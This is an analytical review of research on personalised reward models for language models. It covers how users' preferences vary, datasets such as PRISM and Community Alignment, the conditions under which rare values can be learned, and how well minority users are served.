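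In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much people's tastes vary for 17 properties of chatbots and their answers. They fitted a statistical model to 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Tastes for four of the properties, including headers and tone, hardly varied, but people differed sharply on others. An estimated 46% dislike emoji, and 42% prefer an answer without a table, although the average person prefers one with a table. Fradkin and colleagues assume that the 17 tastes are uncorrelated, so they can't tell from their model whether a few underlying dimensions would explain them all. They also treat every vote as coming from a different person, so some of the variation may be one person's taste changing from day to day.

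The best evidence from real people is about politics. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan) divides the variation in Americans' survey answers on prominent issues into three parts. A single left–right dimension explains about a seventh, stable but idiosyncratic preferences explain three sevenths, and the other three sevenths is unstable. Adding a second dimension doubles ideology's share. If the unstable part stayed the same, two dimensions would still leave half of the stable variation unexplained. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty, 2025) finds a similar pattern in British data and describes electoral politics as highly multidimensional.

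Tastes in chatbot answers may be simpler than political opinions, but nobody has shown this with real users. PRISM and Community Alignment can't settle the question, since Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not improve their predictions on either dataset. A better estimate would need many people to judge the same varied set of responses, and to judge some twice so that researchers could separate stable differences between people from noise.

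### How far outside, and in which direction?

Correlated tastes can also help the small models by leaving people much closer to the hull. Suppose the span of the components captures 90% of the squared length of a person's list of values. The best signed mixture then points 18 degrees away from that person's values. If the differences between responses are spread evenly in all directions, this mixture misranks 10% of pairs of responses. The share misranked rises to 25% if the span captures 50%, and to 40% if it captures 10%. If people varied equally and independently along 50 dimensions, five components would capture about 10% for a typical person. Strong correlations could raise this to 90%, although everyone would still be outside the hull.

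The harm also depends on how a person's values are unusual. If rewards are linear, a difference in intensity alone doesn't change how a person ranks responses. For anyone else outside the hull, the number of wrong predictions depends on how often responses differ in the property that person cares about.

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that tastes vary more for links than for any other feature, but only 4% of answers contain one. A person with an extreme dislike of links would be far from most blends, but the system would rarely have to choose between an answer with a link and one without. Answers differ in length in almost every comparison. If every component favours longer answers, a blend will often be wrong about the estimated 9% of people who prefer shorter ones, even when their preference is mild.

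Counting wrong predictions can understate the harm when the stakes are high. A religious rule about medical treatment might affect as few answers as a dislike of links does, but one wrong answer could matter far more to someone who follows the rule.

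## What must the training data contain before a value can be learned?

People's choices between responses reveal a value only if the responses differ in the property someone cares about and the people choosing differ in how they judge it. No mixing rule can compensate for data that lacks either kind of variation.

Under a linear reward, both requirements follow from the formula θ · d, which multiplies a person's values by the difference between two responses' features. A property that never varies between the responses has no effect on anyone's choices. If no rater puts weight on a property, their choices carry no information about which responses have it.

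### Responses have to differ

Suppose the third feature is religious content, and both responses in every pair have the same amount of it. The third entry of d is then always zero, so the person at (1, 0, 2) answers every question as someone at (1, 0, 0) would. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help to tell them apart.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Developers usually produce candidate responses by sampling several times from a language model. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, people rarely get the chance to choose it.

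Researchers sometimes remove variation on purpose. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) told the chatbots to keep their answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. This was sensible for a study of values, but a reward model trained on PRISM can learn little about who likes long answers. The number of models also affects variation. Participants first rated answers from up to four models, and later rated pairs from a single model, which were more alike and received closer scores.

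### What people chose and what models wrote

To test whether models offer the range of answers people want, Zhang and colleagues gave people and language models the same 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or writing help. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 randomly chosen prompts and picked a favourite from four responses to each. Three responses were hand-curated, with one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

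The analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, which emphasise reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression, which emphasises individual autonomy. Of the prompts, 70% addressed one of these dimensions. A choice scored 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, 0.5 if balanced and 1 if secular-rational or self-expressive. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, excluding prompts where they picked the Llama answer. Scores clustered around the balanced point, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

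The researchers then had 21 language models answer the prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced response that people had seen. In English, almost every model score was on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension, so they lie outside the convex hull of the models' scores. This method can overstate the match, because it counts people as matched even if they are more secular than every model.

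However, the survey probably overstates how much people differ. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each score is based on roughly seven choices, or fewer if the person sometimes picked the Llama answer. Someone choosing at random among the three curated responses would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time. The evidence that models lean one way is stronger, because each model answered every prompt many times.

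### Asking for answers that disagree

When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers separately from the same model, at least one was traditional 15% of the time and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time, averaged across models. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, had no consistent effect on these rates.

They solve this by asking one model for all four answers together, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither. If answers were sampled separately and each had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage from four answers would mean a chance of about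 4% each, and reaching 60% would take 23 answers per prompt.

Even with this method, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, so a value it doesn't associate with the prompt will still be missing.

Researchers disagree about how uniform language models are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6%. The answers also included 35 other comparisons, most of them rare. They also object that the original study collected no human answers for comparison, and that its threshold for calling two answers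 similar was too low, since 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas passed it.

These objections have less force against the Community Alignment study, which compared models with people on the same prompts and scored specific values instead of overall similarity. The two teams also agree that changing the prompt can make answers more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did so reliably, which suggests that models can write rarer answers but seldom do so by default.

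### Training on the two kinds of candidates

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether better candidates help a model learn a value. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three datasets that differed only in where the candidate responses came from:

- one Llama model, sampled separately each time
- the 21 models that PRISM originally used, also sampled separately
- one Llama model asked for diverse answers together

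For each of the four values at the ends of the two dimensions, a GPT-4o judge picked the response that expressed it better. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways. One put ten examples in the prompt, and the other three were standard fine-tuning methods. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's.

With separately sampled candidates, the fine-tuned models won close to half of these comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing about the value. Sampling candidates from 21 models instead of one didn't solve the problem. With diverse candidates from a single model, they won around 70% to 90%. Learning improved even for secular-rational and self-expression values, which the separately sampled candidates already expressed. The formula predicts this, because picking the most secular of four secular answers reveals little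 about secularism.

GPT-4o, rather than people, made all the choices in this experiment. It agreed with hand-made labels on 85.8% of test comparisons for the traditional–secular dimension and 78.3% for the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors affect all three datasets alike. That is a good reason to trust the comparison between datasets, but a weaker reason to trust the win rates themselves, because a model can score well by learning what GPT-4o considers traditional, whether or not a traditional person would agree. GPT-4o also applied a single value to every prompt, whereas people have mixed and often mild preferences that are harder to learn.

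The researchers acknowledge that two dimensions can't cover everything people value. They chose broad ones to strengthen the negative result, because if a model can't learn about two of the world's largest value divides from the data, it probably can't learn about subtler ones either. But success on these dimensions doesn't show that a request for diverse values would produce, say, a recipe that follows a particular religion's dietary rules.

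### People have to differ too

Suppose now that the responses vary in every way, but every rater values detail and humour equally. A response with 3 units of detail and 1 of humour is worth 4 to every rater, and so is one with 1 unit of detail and 3 of humour. Most personalised systems learn the features from people's choices, so they can't learn to tell these two responses apart. This doesn't matter for the raters, but a newcomer who likes detail and dislikes humour equally strongly would value the first response at 2 and the second at −2.

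*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) states a general condition for methods that learn shared features and personal weights together, as LoRe and PReF do. The users' weight vectors must span every direction in which an error in the features could change which response is best for someone; other errors don't matter.

In symbols, user i's reward for a response is λᵢ · φ, where φ is the response's list of J true features and λᵢ is the user's list of weights. If the system has learned φ′ instead, the error is g = φ′ − φ. With the right weights, user i's reward is then wrong by λᵢ · g, and the average squared error over all U users is

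ρ₁(λ₁ · g)² + … + ρ_U(λ_U · g)² = gᵀGg, where G = ρ₁λ₁λ₁ᵀ + … + ρ_Uλ_Uλ_Uᵀ

Here ρᵢ is user i's share of the interactions, and G is a J-by-J matrix that summarises how the users' weights vary. If gᵀGg is zero, the error changes nobody's predicted choices, and no amount of data from these users will reveal it. Kang requires the average of gᵀGg over responses to stay above a fixed positive number for every error that would noticeably worsen the recommendations, even when the learned weights are almost exactly right. The condition holds if the users' weights span all J dimensions, which takes at least J users.

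In the example, every rater is at (1, 1). An error of g = (1, −1), which overstates detail and understates humour by the same amount, gives gᵀGg = 0. If half the raters were at (1, −1) instead, gᵀGg would be 2. If only 1% were, it would be 0.04, and detecting the error would take roughly 50 times as many comparisons as with half. A few unusual raters are enough to satisfy the condition, but the system may learn very slowly from them.

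Kang measures success by regret, the reward that users lose when the system recommends something other than their best response. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its latest estimates has total regret that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the theorem implies that regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for every learner in a broad class. Each tenfold increase in use would then add at least a similar amount of regret.

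The theorem is about a finite set of known users, and for them the second half seems never to apply. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each user's best response beats every alternative by a fixed margin. Under the same assumptions, another of Kang's lemmas shows that any error which noticeably harms the known users also changes their choice probabilities by a detectable amount. Kang proves separately that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. Together, these results imply that the condition holds whenever the assumptions do. The detail and humour example shows why, since the error that the raters' choices couldn't reveal did those raters no harm.

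The users this kind of error can harm are newcomers, and the theorem doesn't cover them. If a newcomer's weights are a signed mixture of the known users' weights, their reward is the same mixture of the known users' rewards, which the data can determine. If the newcomer's weights lie outside the span of the known users' weights, the data don't determine the newcomer's reward. Park and colleagues give a guarantee for newcomers, but they assume that the known users' weights cover every direction.

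Kang's simulations use ten artificial users with ten features and satisfy the diversity condition, so they don't test what happens without it. Learning was also slow. In the fastest of three runs, the last consequential mistake came after more than 100,000 comparisons. That is about 10,000 per user, while the median PRISM participant made 19.

### Rubrics make raters look alike

A strict rubric can hide differences between people, and *PAL* suggests this happened in Pick-a-Pic. In Kang's terms, the rubric pulls everyone's weight vector towards a single direction. *PAL* adds that some projects monitor labellers' performance, and that a small fraction of labellers often supplies a disproportionate share of the data.

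*PAL* reports that its method beat the best earlier reward model on the Pick-a-Pic images even with a single prototype, so that improvement can't have come from personalisation. This result fits the idea that the rubric had removed most of the disagreement, but people may simply agree about which images look better. Giving a rubric to a random half of the raters would help to separate the two explanations.

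Whether a rubric is a mistake depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement from raters who supply evidence. For the first role, it makes sense to pick people who will reproduce the designers' views and to test them against model answers. If the aim is to find out what a community thinks, as in a poll, raters need no special qualifications, and such a test could screen out people whose views the developer needs. Problems are likely when a developer collects data for the first purpose and later uses it to learn the components of a personalised system.

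PRISM let its participants choose their own topics and gave them no definition of a good response. In its opening survey, they differed most on how important it is that a model reflect their values. Those ratings varied widely and averaged 54 out of 100, while the average ratings for being factual, fluent and helpful were between 86 and 89, with little spread. Data collected mostly on factual tasks might therefore show little disagreement even without a rubric.

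Some disagreement between raters is only noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering raters by consistency suits personalisation better than testing them against the designers' answers, because it targets people who contradict themselves rather than people who disagree with the designers. However, the filter isn't neutral, because the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction.

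### Who gives the feedback

Zhang and colleagues compare three public datasets, including HH, an older collection of choices about helpful and harmless answers:

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Records who made each choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | Yes |

A developer can't learn personal weights from HH, because it doesn't link choices to people. PRISM does, but only one person judged each prompt, so it's hard to tell whether two people differ or just saw different questions. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers hired these raters through a data-labelling company rather than drawing them from the 15,000 survey participants, and 2,215 of the raters form a group balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

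Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They matched their British and American samples to census data and ran 33 separate studies in other countries, with quotas to give each region of the world a similar share. But all the participants spoke English, and the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

A sample that matches the census is good for estimating what a population wants on average, but it isn't the best for learning a rare value. If 1% of people hold a value, a representative sample of 1,500 contains about 15 of them. Recruiting more of them than their share of the population would make the value easier to learn. In the earlier example, learning was slow for the same reason: only 1% of the raters were unusual.

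The choice of raters also changes how a model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people from the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned separate models on different groups' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on the study's scale, than those tuned on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models tuned on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models tuned on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These effects held across seven models, but they are small. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the men's and women's models.

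Demographic quotas are only a rough way to find people with different values. Ali and colleagues measured how much people within each group agreed on toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A developer could fill every quota and still miss a value that is unrelated to group membership, or that few people in any group hold.

Developers can also recruit a varied group and then discard the variation. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating, toxicity fell by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when they used the majority's rating for each answer and 0.039 when they used only answers on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the last method left little data. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because averaging the ratings leaves one per answer, as majority voting does,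 but reduced toxicity by 0.229. But lower toxicity doesn't show that the models learned any minority's values.

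## Which users are served worse, and how good is the evidence?

In simulations, personalised reward models predict the choices of people with rare preferences much less accurately than everyone else's. The evidence from real people is far weaker. On the main public datasets, models that give each person their own weights barely improve on a single reward shared by everybody. The people whose choices a model predicts worst may have unusual values, but they may also have given inconsistent answers or, by chance, been tested on questions where the model does badly.

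### Rare preferences in simulated populations

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how common each simulated user's preferences were and compared this with how well several reward models predicted that user's choices. Their measure, the support rate, is the share of other users who would make the same choice as the user, averaged over all the comparisons the user has made. With 100 users and 20 comparisons each, there are 99 × 20 = 1,980 checks per user. If the others agree in 792 of them, the user's support rate is 40%.

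The first dataset, Personal-LLM, has 100 simulated users. Each prompt comes with eight responses from language models, and ten existing reward models score every response. Each simulated user is a list of ten weights, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten reward model scores. Each user's highest-scoring response counts as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The 15% of users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

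The second dataset, DSP, has 500 simulated users, each of whom prefers one of five response styles. Of these users, 60% prefer an academic style and 25% a business style. The other 15% are the minority, with 5% each preferring an entertaining style, a literary style, and a model's ordinary answer, without role-play. The preferred response is always the one in the user's style, and the researchers pick the rejected one at random from the other four.

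They compared a single shared reward with three personalised methods. VPL compresses a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, GPO learns to predict new choices from examples of earlier ones, and P-RLHF learns a list of numbers for each user and places it before the prompt. The last two rows of the table show remedies.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
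|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| VPL | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Reweighting | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO served minority users worse than a model that ignored who was asking. GPO's 34% is well below chance, so it must often have predicted the majority's choice for minority users. On DSP, both methods behaved almost exactly like the shared reward. A model that ranked the academic answer first for everyone, the business answer second and the other three last would score 25% on the minority, not far below their scores.

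P-RLHF did much better, but a gap of 19 percentage points remained on Personal-LLM. P-RLHF was about 5 points less accurate for users whose support rate was 10 points lower, compared with 8 points for GPO.

### Rare but not inexpressible

Lying outside the convex hull can't explain these gaps. The weights that define a Personal-LLM user are non-negative and sum to one, so every user lies inside the hull of the ten reward models. Most users sit almost exactly on its corners, because Zhao and colleagues drew the weights from a distribution that gives a typical user nearly all the weight on a single reward model. The 100 users therefore fall roughly into ten kinds, and the 15 in the minority are probably near-copies of one or two reward models that often disagree with the rest.

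Each minority user had supplied 20 training comparisons, as many as anyone else, so they weren't newcomers either. The methods in the table also don't restrict anyone to simplex weights. The minority's disadvantage was that few other users shared their preferences. When a model trains on everybody's choices together, common preferences contribute most of the corrections, and the model can reduce its total error considerably without learning the rare ones.

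Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers continued training the model that had been trained on everyone, this time using only the minority's choices, about 300 comparisons in Personal-LLM. Its accuracy on the minority rose from 70% to 87%, so this kind of network can evidently represent the minority's preferences, and the data was enough to learn them. But accuracy on the majority fell from 89% to 74%, so a developer couldn't give this model to everyone.

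PAFO tries to keep both abilities in one model:

1. Train a model on everyone's choices, to act as the majority's teacher.
2. Copy it and continue training each copy on one minority group's choices, to make a teacher for that group.
3. Start the final model from one of the minority teachers and train it on everyone. It learns both from people's actual choices and from the probabilities that their own group's teacher assigns to them.

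The developer needs to know each user's group during training but not afterwards. On Personal-LLM, PAFO correctly predicted 75% of the minority's choices and 91% of the majority's, more than P-RLHF did for either group. The minority's gain was less than a third of its gain from the specialist model.

Simple reweighting, which counts each minority comparison 1.1 to 1.3 times in training, did almost as well as PAFO. PAFO correctly predicted 225 of the minority's 300 test comparisons in Personal-LLM and reweighting predicted 220, a difference that could easily be chance. PAFO has a clearer advantage on DSP, where reweighting lowered the majority's score by two points and PAFO did not lower it.

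A system that mixes only a few components could still exclude rare kinds of user. With two components and ten kinds of user, training would place both components where most users are, and the rarest kinds could end up outside the hull. *PAL* reports a similar result from fitting two prototypes to three groups. Zhao and colleagues didn't test any method that mixes prototypes or basis reward functions, so the size of this effect in their populations is unknown.

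DSP also shows how artificial a simulated minority can be. In one example, a user with the literary taste asks what a successful job hunt requires and prefers a rhyming answer that advises them to "dress like a star". P-RLHF's scores gave that answer a 2% chance of being preferred, and PAFO's gave it 66%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use human judges to check how this kind of unfairness appears in practice.

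### Real raters disagree less

Labelling the bottom 15% as a minority guarantees that every population has one, even a population whose members agree about almost everything. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an absolute standard, under which someone is a minority user if the majority's vote matches their choices less than half the time.

By this standard, only one of the three populations they examined contains minority users, and it is simulated. In that population, a version of Personal-LLM with eight users, the majority's vote matched 33% to 93% of a user's choices, depending on the user. In the other simulated population, built from the opposed styles that Jang and colleagues used, the range was 51% to 59%. For the five most prolific workers in TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries that *PAL* relabelled, it was 81% to 87%. The TL;DR figures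 probably overstate agreement somewhat, because the vote includes the worker's own choice. The dataset's makers had also kept only labellers who agreed sufficiently with them.

Dong and colleagues point out that a person's own consistency limits what personalisation can achieve. If someone would answer 10% of questions differently on another day, no model can reliably predict more than about 90% of their choices. They think people are probably no more consistent than that. For the TL;DR workers, a personalised model could then gain at most 3 to 9 points over the majority's vote. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so a personalised model can gain much more in simulations.

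### Personal weights that add nothing

To find out how much personal weights contribute on real data, Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, calculates the reward for a response as

reward = e · V(w + δ)

Here e is the response's embedding, V holds the K learned components, w is the list of shared weights, and δ is the individual's departure from w. The entries can be positive or negative. Setting every δ to zero leaves one reward for the whole population, so the change in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contribute.

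The researchers first checked the method on their 60 artificial users with opposed tastes, who all judged the same 1,200 responses. For 37% of the pairs, at least one user preferred the first response and another preferred the second. Simplex weights needed two components to predict these users' choices as well as signed weights did with one. Since one extra component was enough to match signed weights, the result is not evidence that a simplex model with many components excludes many people.

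These artificial users needed personalisation. In one run, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices, a reward fitted to the user predicted 91%, and a reward fitted to a randomly chosen other user predicted 58%.

In data from real people, that last difference disappeared. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, a reward fitted to someone else predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own did. On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy from 64%, the score of an existing reward model, to 67%. The personal parts lowered it by 0.07 percentage points, less than the 0.19-point spread between runs. The shared part raised accuracy almost as much for 60 people whose data hadn't contributed to it.

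The researchers then looked for reasons why their method might have missed individual differences:

- A penalty discourages large values of δ and could have suppressed real differences. Removing it made no difference.
- People with more data might benefit more. But neither the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons nor the 37 with at least 250 showed any gain.
- The method might be unable to detect personal preferences from as few comparisons as PRISM contains. But it did find the opposed preferences that the researchers planted in PRISM's embeddings, with 15 comparisons per person.

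The samples were modest. The Community Alignment analysis used 200 English-speaking raters and 9,010 test comparisons, and the PRISM analysis used 1,029 people and 15,754 test comparisons. All the embeddings came from one reward model.

### A correction to LoRe

Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's published code for the simplex-weighted comparison and found a fault in it. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. Correcting this cut LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model it started from. In private correspondence, LoRe's authors indicated that the fault had affected their published figures.

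This problem probably doesn't affect LoRe's results on the real TL;DR workers, because a model that could use the punctuation would have scored far above 67%.

The corrected version still did badly on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised its data. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in how the two methods discourage memorisation, so it should not be blamed on simplex weights.

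### What the null result could mean

These people may have differed little on the questions they saw. The two-way exchange of fitted rewards suggests this, as does a further test in which the researchers split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The reward from one half predicted the other half's choices to within 0.2 points of how well that half's own reward predicted them. However, Fradkin and colleagues estimated large differences in taste for emoji and tables on Arena, so people's tastes in chatbot answers probably do differ in general. The questions and responses in these datasets may have done little to reveal those differences.

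The data may also be too thin to reveal real differences. The test with a planted preference is only weak evidence against this, because the preference was so large. Even at the lowest strength tested, it was half the typical length of the difference between two responses' embeddings. If those differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate would be about 1/64 of that length, so the planted preference would be about 32 times as large as a typical coordinate. It also divided everyone into two opposed groups, while a real population might have hundreds of weaker preferences, each shared by a few people.

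An average can also hide a small group. Suppose 4 of the 200 Community Alignment raters had unusual values, and personal weights raised prediction accuracy for them by 10 points. The average would rise by 0.2 points, about the same as the spread between runs. With ten such raters, it would rise by 0.5 points, which the experiment could probably have detected. The null result is therefore good evidence against large benefits for many people, but it doesn't rule out large benefits for a few.

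Finally, the embeddings may not record what people disagree about. They came from a reward model trained to score responses for people in general, and this training may not have preserved properties that only some users care about. Neither control can rule this out, because both assume that the embeddings contain the relevant information. The researchers inserted PRISM's planted preference directly into the embeddings and calculated the artificial users' choices from embeddings too. Repeating the analysis with several other models' embeddings would be a useful check.

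Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their method found no reliable benefit with this representation and data, not that individual preferences are absent.

### Shared rewards are hard to beat

Other studies also found that personalised methods struggle to beat one shared reward on PRISM. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 1,287 participants. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained on 1,232 participants and tested on 139 newcomers.

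| Method | Accuracy on PRISM, Cai and colleagues | Accuracy on PRISM, Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 64.4% | 77.9% |
| PReF | Not tested | 74.3% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 68.4% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | Not tested |

Only Meta Reward Modeling, the method Cai and colleagues propose, came out ahead, by half a point. It mixes two base reward functions and learns initial weights that usually need only one adjustment to suit a new user.

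The right-hand column is weak evidence that PReF's signed weights work better than the simplex weights of PAL and LoRe, because small technical choices matter more than that difference. Rezk and colleagues' shared model takes its score from the last token of a response. When they averaged the scores of all the tokens instead, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 77.9% to 62.1%. A gap of a few points between two personalised methods could easily come from such details.

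On TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues got the opposite result. PAL scored 87.0% and LoRe 82.6%, against 73.7% for the shared reward. But the users' preferences in this test are probably artificial. It has 10 training users and 31 newcomers, the same numbers as the dataset that *PAL* relabelled by summary length, and Rezk and colleagues describe its preferences as simple and binary. When Cai and colleagues tested 40 TL;DR workers with 100 training comparisons each, PAL scored lower than the shared reward and LoRe beat it by only half a point.

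*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for individual needs. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer that met those needs and one that avoided them. Human raters scored both answers highly for general quality, but for meeting the person's needs they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model tested picked the right answer 76% of the time on its best topic. When the researchers gave a language model the list, it picked the right answer 98% to 99% of the time.

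The gap is real, but most of these reward models received no information about the person, so the 76% measures how well general quality predicts individual needs, not how well personalisation works. General quality may not explain the whole 76% either. The researchers trained a simple classifier only on how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of", and it picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time.

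PAL scored between 49% and 51% on this benchmark, no better than guessing. This isn't a fair test of PAL's usual method, which needs several comparisons from each person. The benchmark has only one question per person, so Ma and colleagues had to replace the usual fitting step with a network that predicts each person's weights. They report results by topic rather than by type of user, and one question is too few to tell whether a model serves a particular person badly.

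### The worst-served tenth

Cai and colleagues also looked at the people whose choices each model predicted worst. To help them, Meta Reward Modeling gives more weight in training to people whose choices are hard to predict. It correctly predicted only 37.9% of choices for the worst-served tenth of PRISM participants, compared with 64.8% for all participants. Without the extra weight, it predicted 37.5% for that tenth.

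An accuracy of 38% looks alarming, because a coin flip would do better. But the researchers identified these people by their test accuracy, and each person had few test comparisons. Some people will always do badly by chance. Suppose a model could predict everyone's choices equally well, with 65% accuracy, and tested each person on ten comparisons, about half of the 19 that a typical PRISM participant made. The results would look like this:

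| Group | Accuracy measured by Cai and colleagues | Accuracy expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-served 10% | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst-served 20% | 43.4% | 44% |
| Worst-served half | 52.8% | 53% |

Luck alone could therefore produce almost exactly the pattern that Cai and colleagues found. The model may still have served some people worse than others. If each person had 20 test comparisons, luck would lower the worst tenth's accuracy only to about 46%, and part of the gap would be real. But these figures don't clearly show a distinct group whose values the model can't represent.

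A fairer test would use half of each person's test comparisons to identify the worst-served people, then measure accuracy for them on the other half. If it returned to about 65%, their low scores were only bad luck. TL;DR suits this question better because each worker has well over a thousand test comparisons. Cai and colleagues mention accuracy below chance only for PRISM.

### Predictions and responses

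Prediction accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how well users are served, because they receive responses rather than predictions. Rezk and colleagues studied responses by using each user's reward to steer a shared model as it generated text. At each step, the system added the reward to the model's score for each likely next token and picked the token with the highest total.

They then built a dataset of researchers' paper abstracts and the titles those researchers had written, to compare a system's title with the real one. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles of almost the same quality. Showing a language model a few of the person's past preferences worked better than any of the reward models, at least for language models with 3 billion parameters or more.

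The gaps in *PAFO* may therefore overstate or understate the difference in what people would receive. A model could predict a minority user's choices well and still write the majority's answer, because the reward had too little influence on the writing. But titles are a narrow test, and closeness to the original wording is only a rough guide to whether someone would be satisfied.

### Grey sheep

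Research on recommender systems has dealt with unusual users for longer. Many of these systems rely on collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people liked, so it works badly for people who aren't similar to anyone else. Researchers call them grey sheep. *A Survey of Recommender System Techniques and the Ecommerce Domain* (2022) defines grey sheep as users whose opinions don't fit any group. It uses "black sheep" for people whose behaviour is so unconventional that recommendations are almost impossible.

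The usual remedy is to rely less on other users. *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) suggests clustering users to identify the grey sheep, then using features of the content in their own profiles. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) describes a clustering method that worked, but in a simulated scenario. Interest in the problem seems uneven, as *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) reviewed recent systems for recommending research papers and found no mention of it.

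Some direct evidence suggests that more data doesn't help poorly served users. *Eigenvalue analogy for confidence estimation in item-based recommender systems* (2018) calculates a confidence score, called an eigenvalue, for each user. For users with very low scores, recommendation quality fell to zero with every algorithm the researchers used. Quality had a correlation of 0.99 with this score and a much weaker one with the number of ratings a user had supplied. Among people with 50 ratings each, some had average scores and others had very low ones. The low scorers may include grey sheep, although a low score doesn't by itself show that a person resembles no group.

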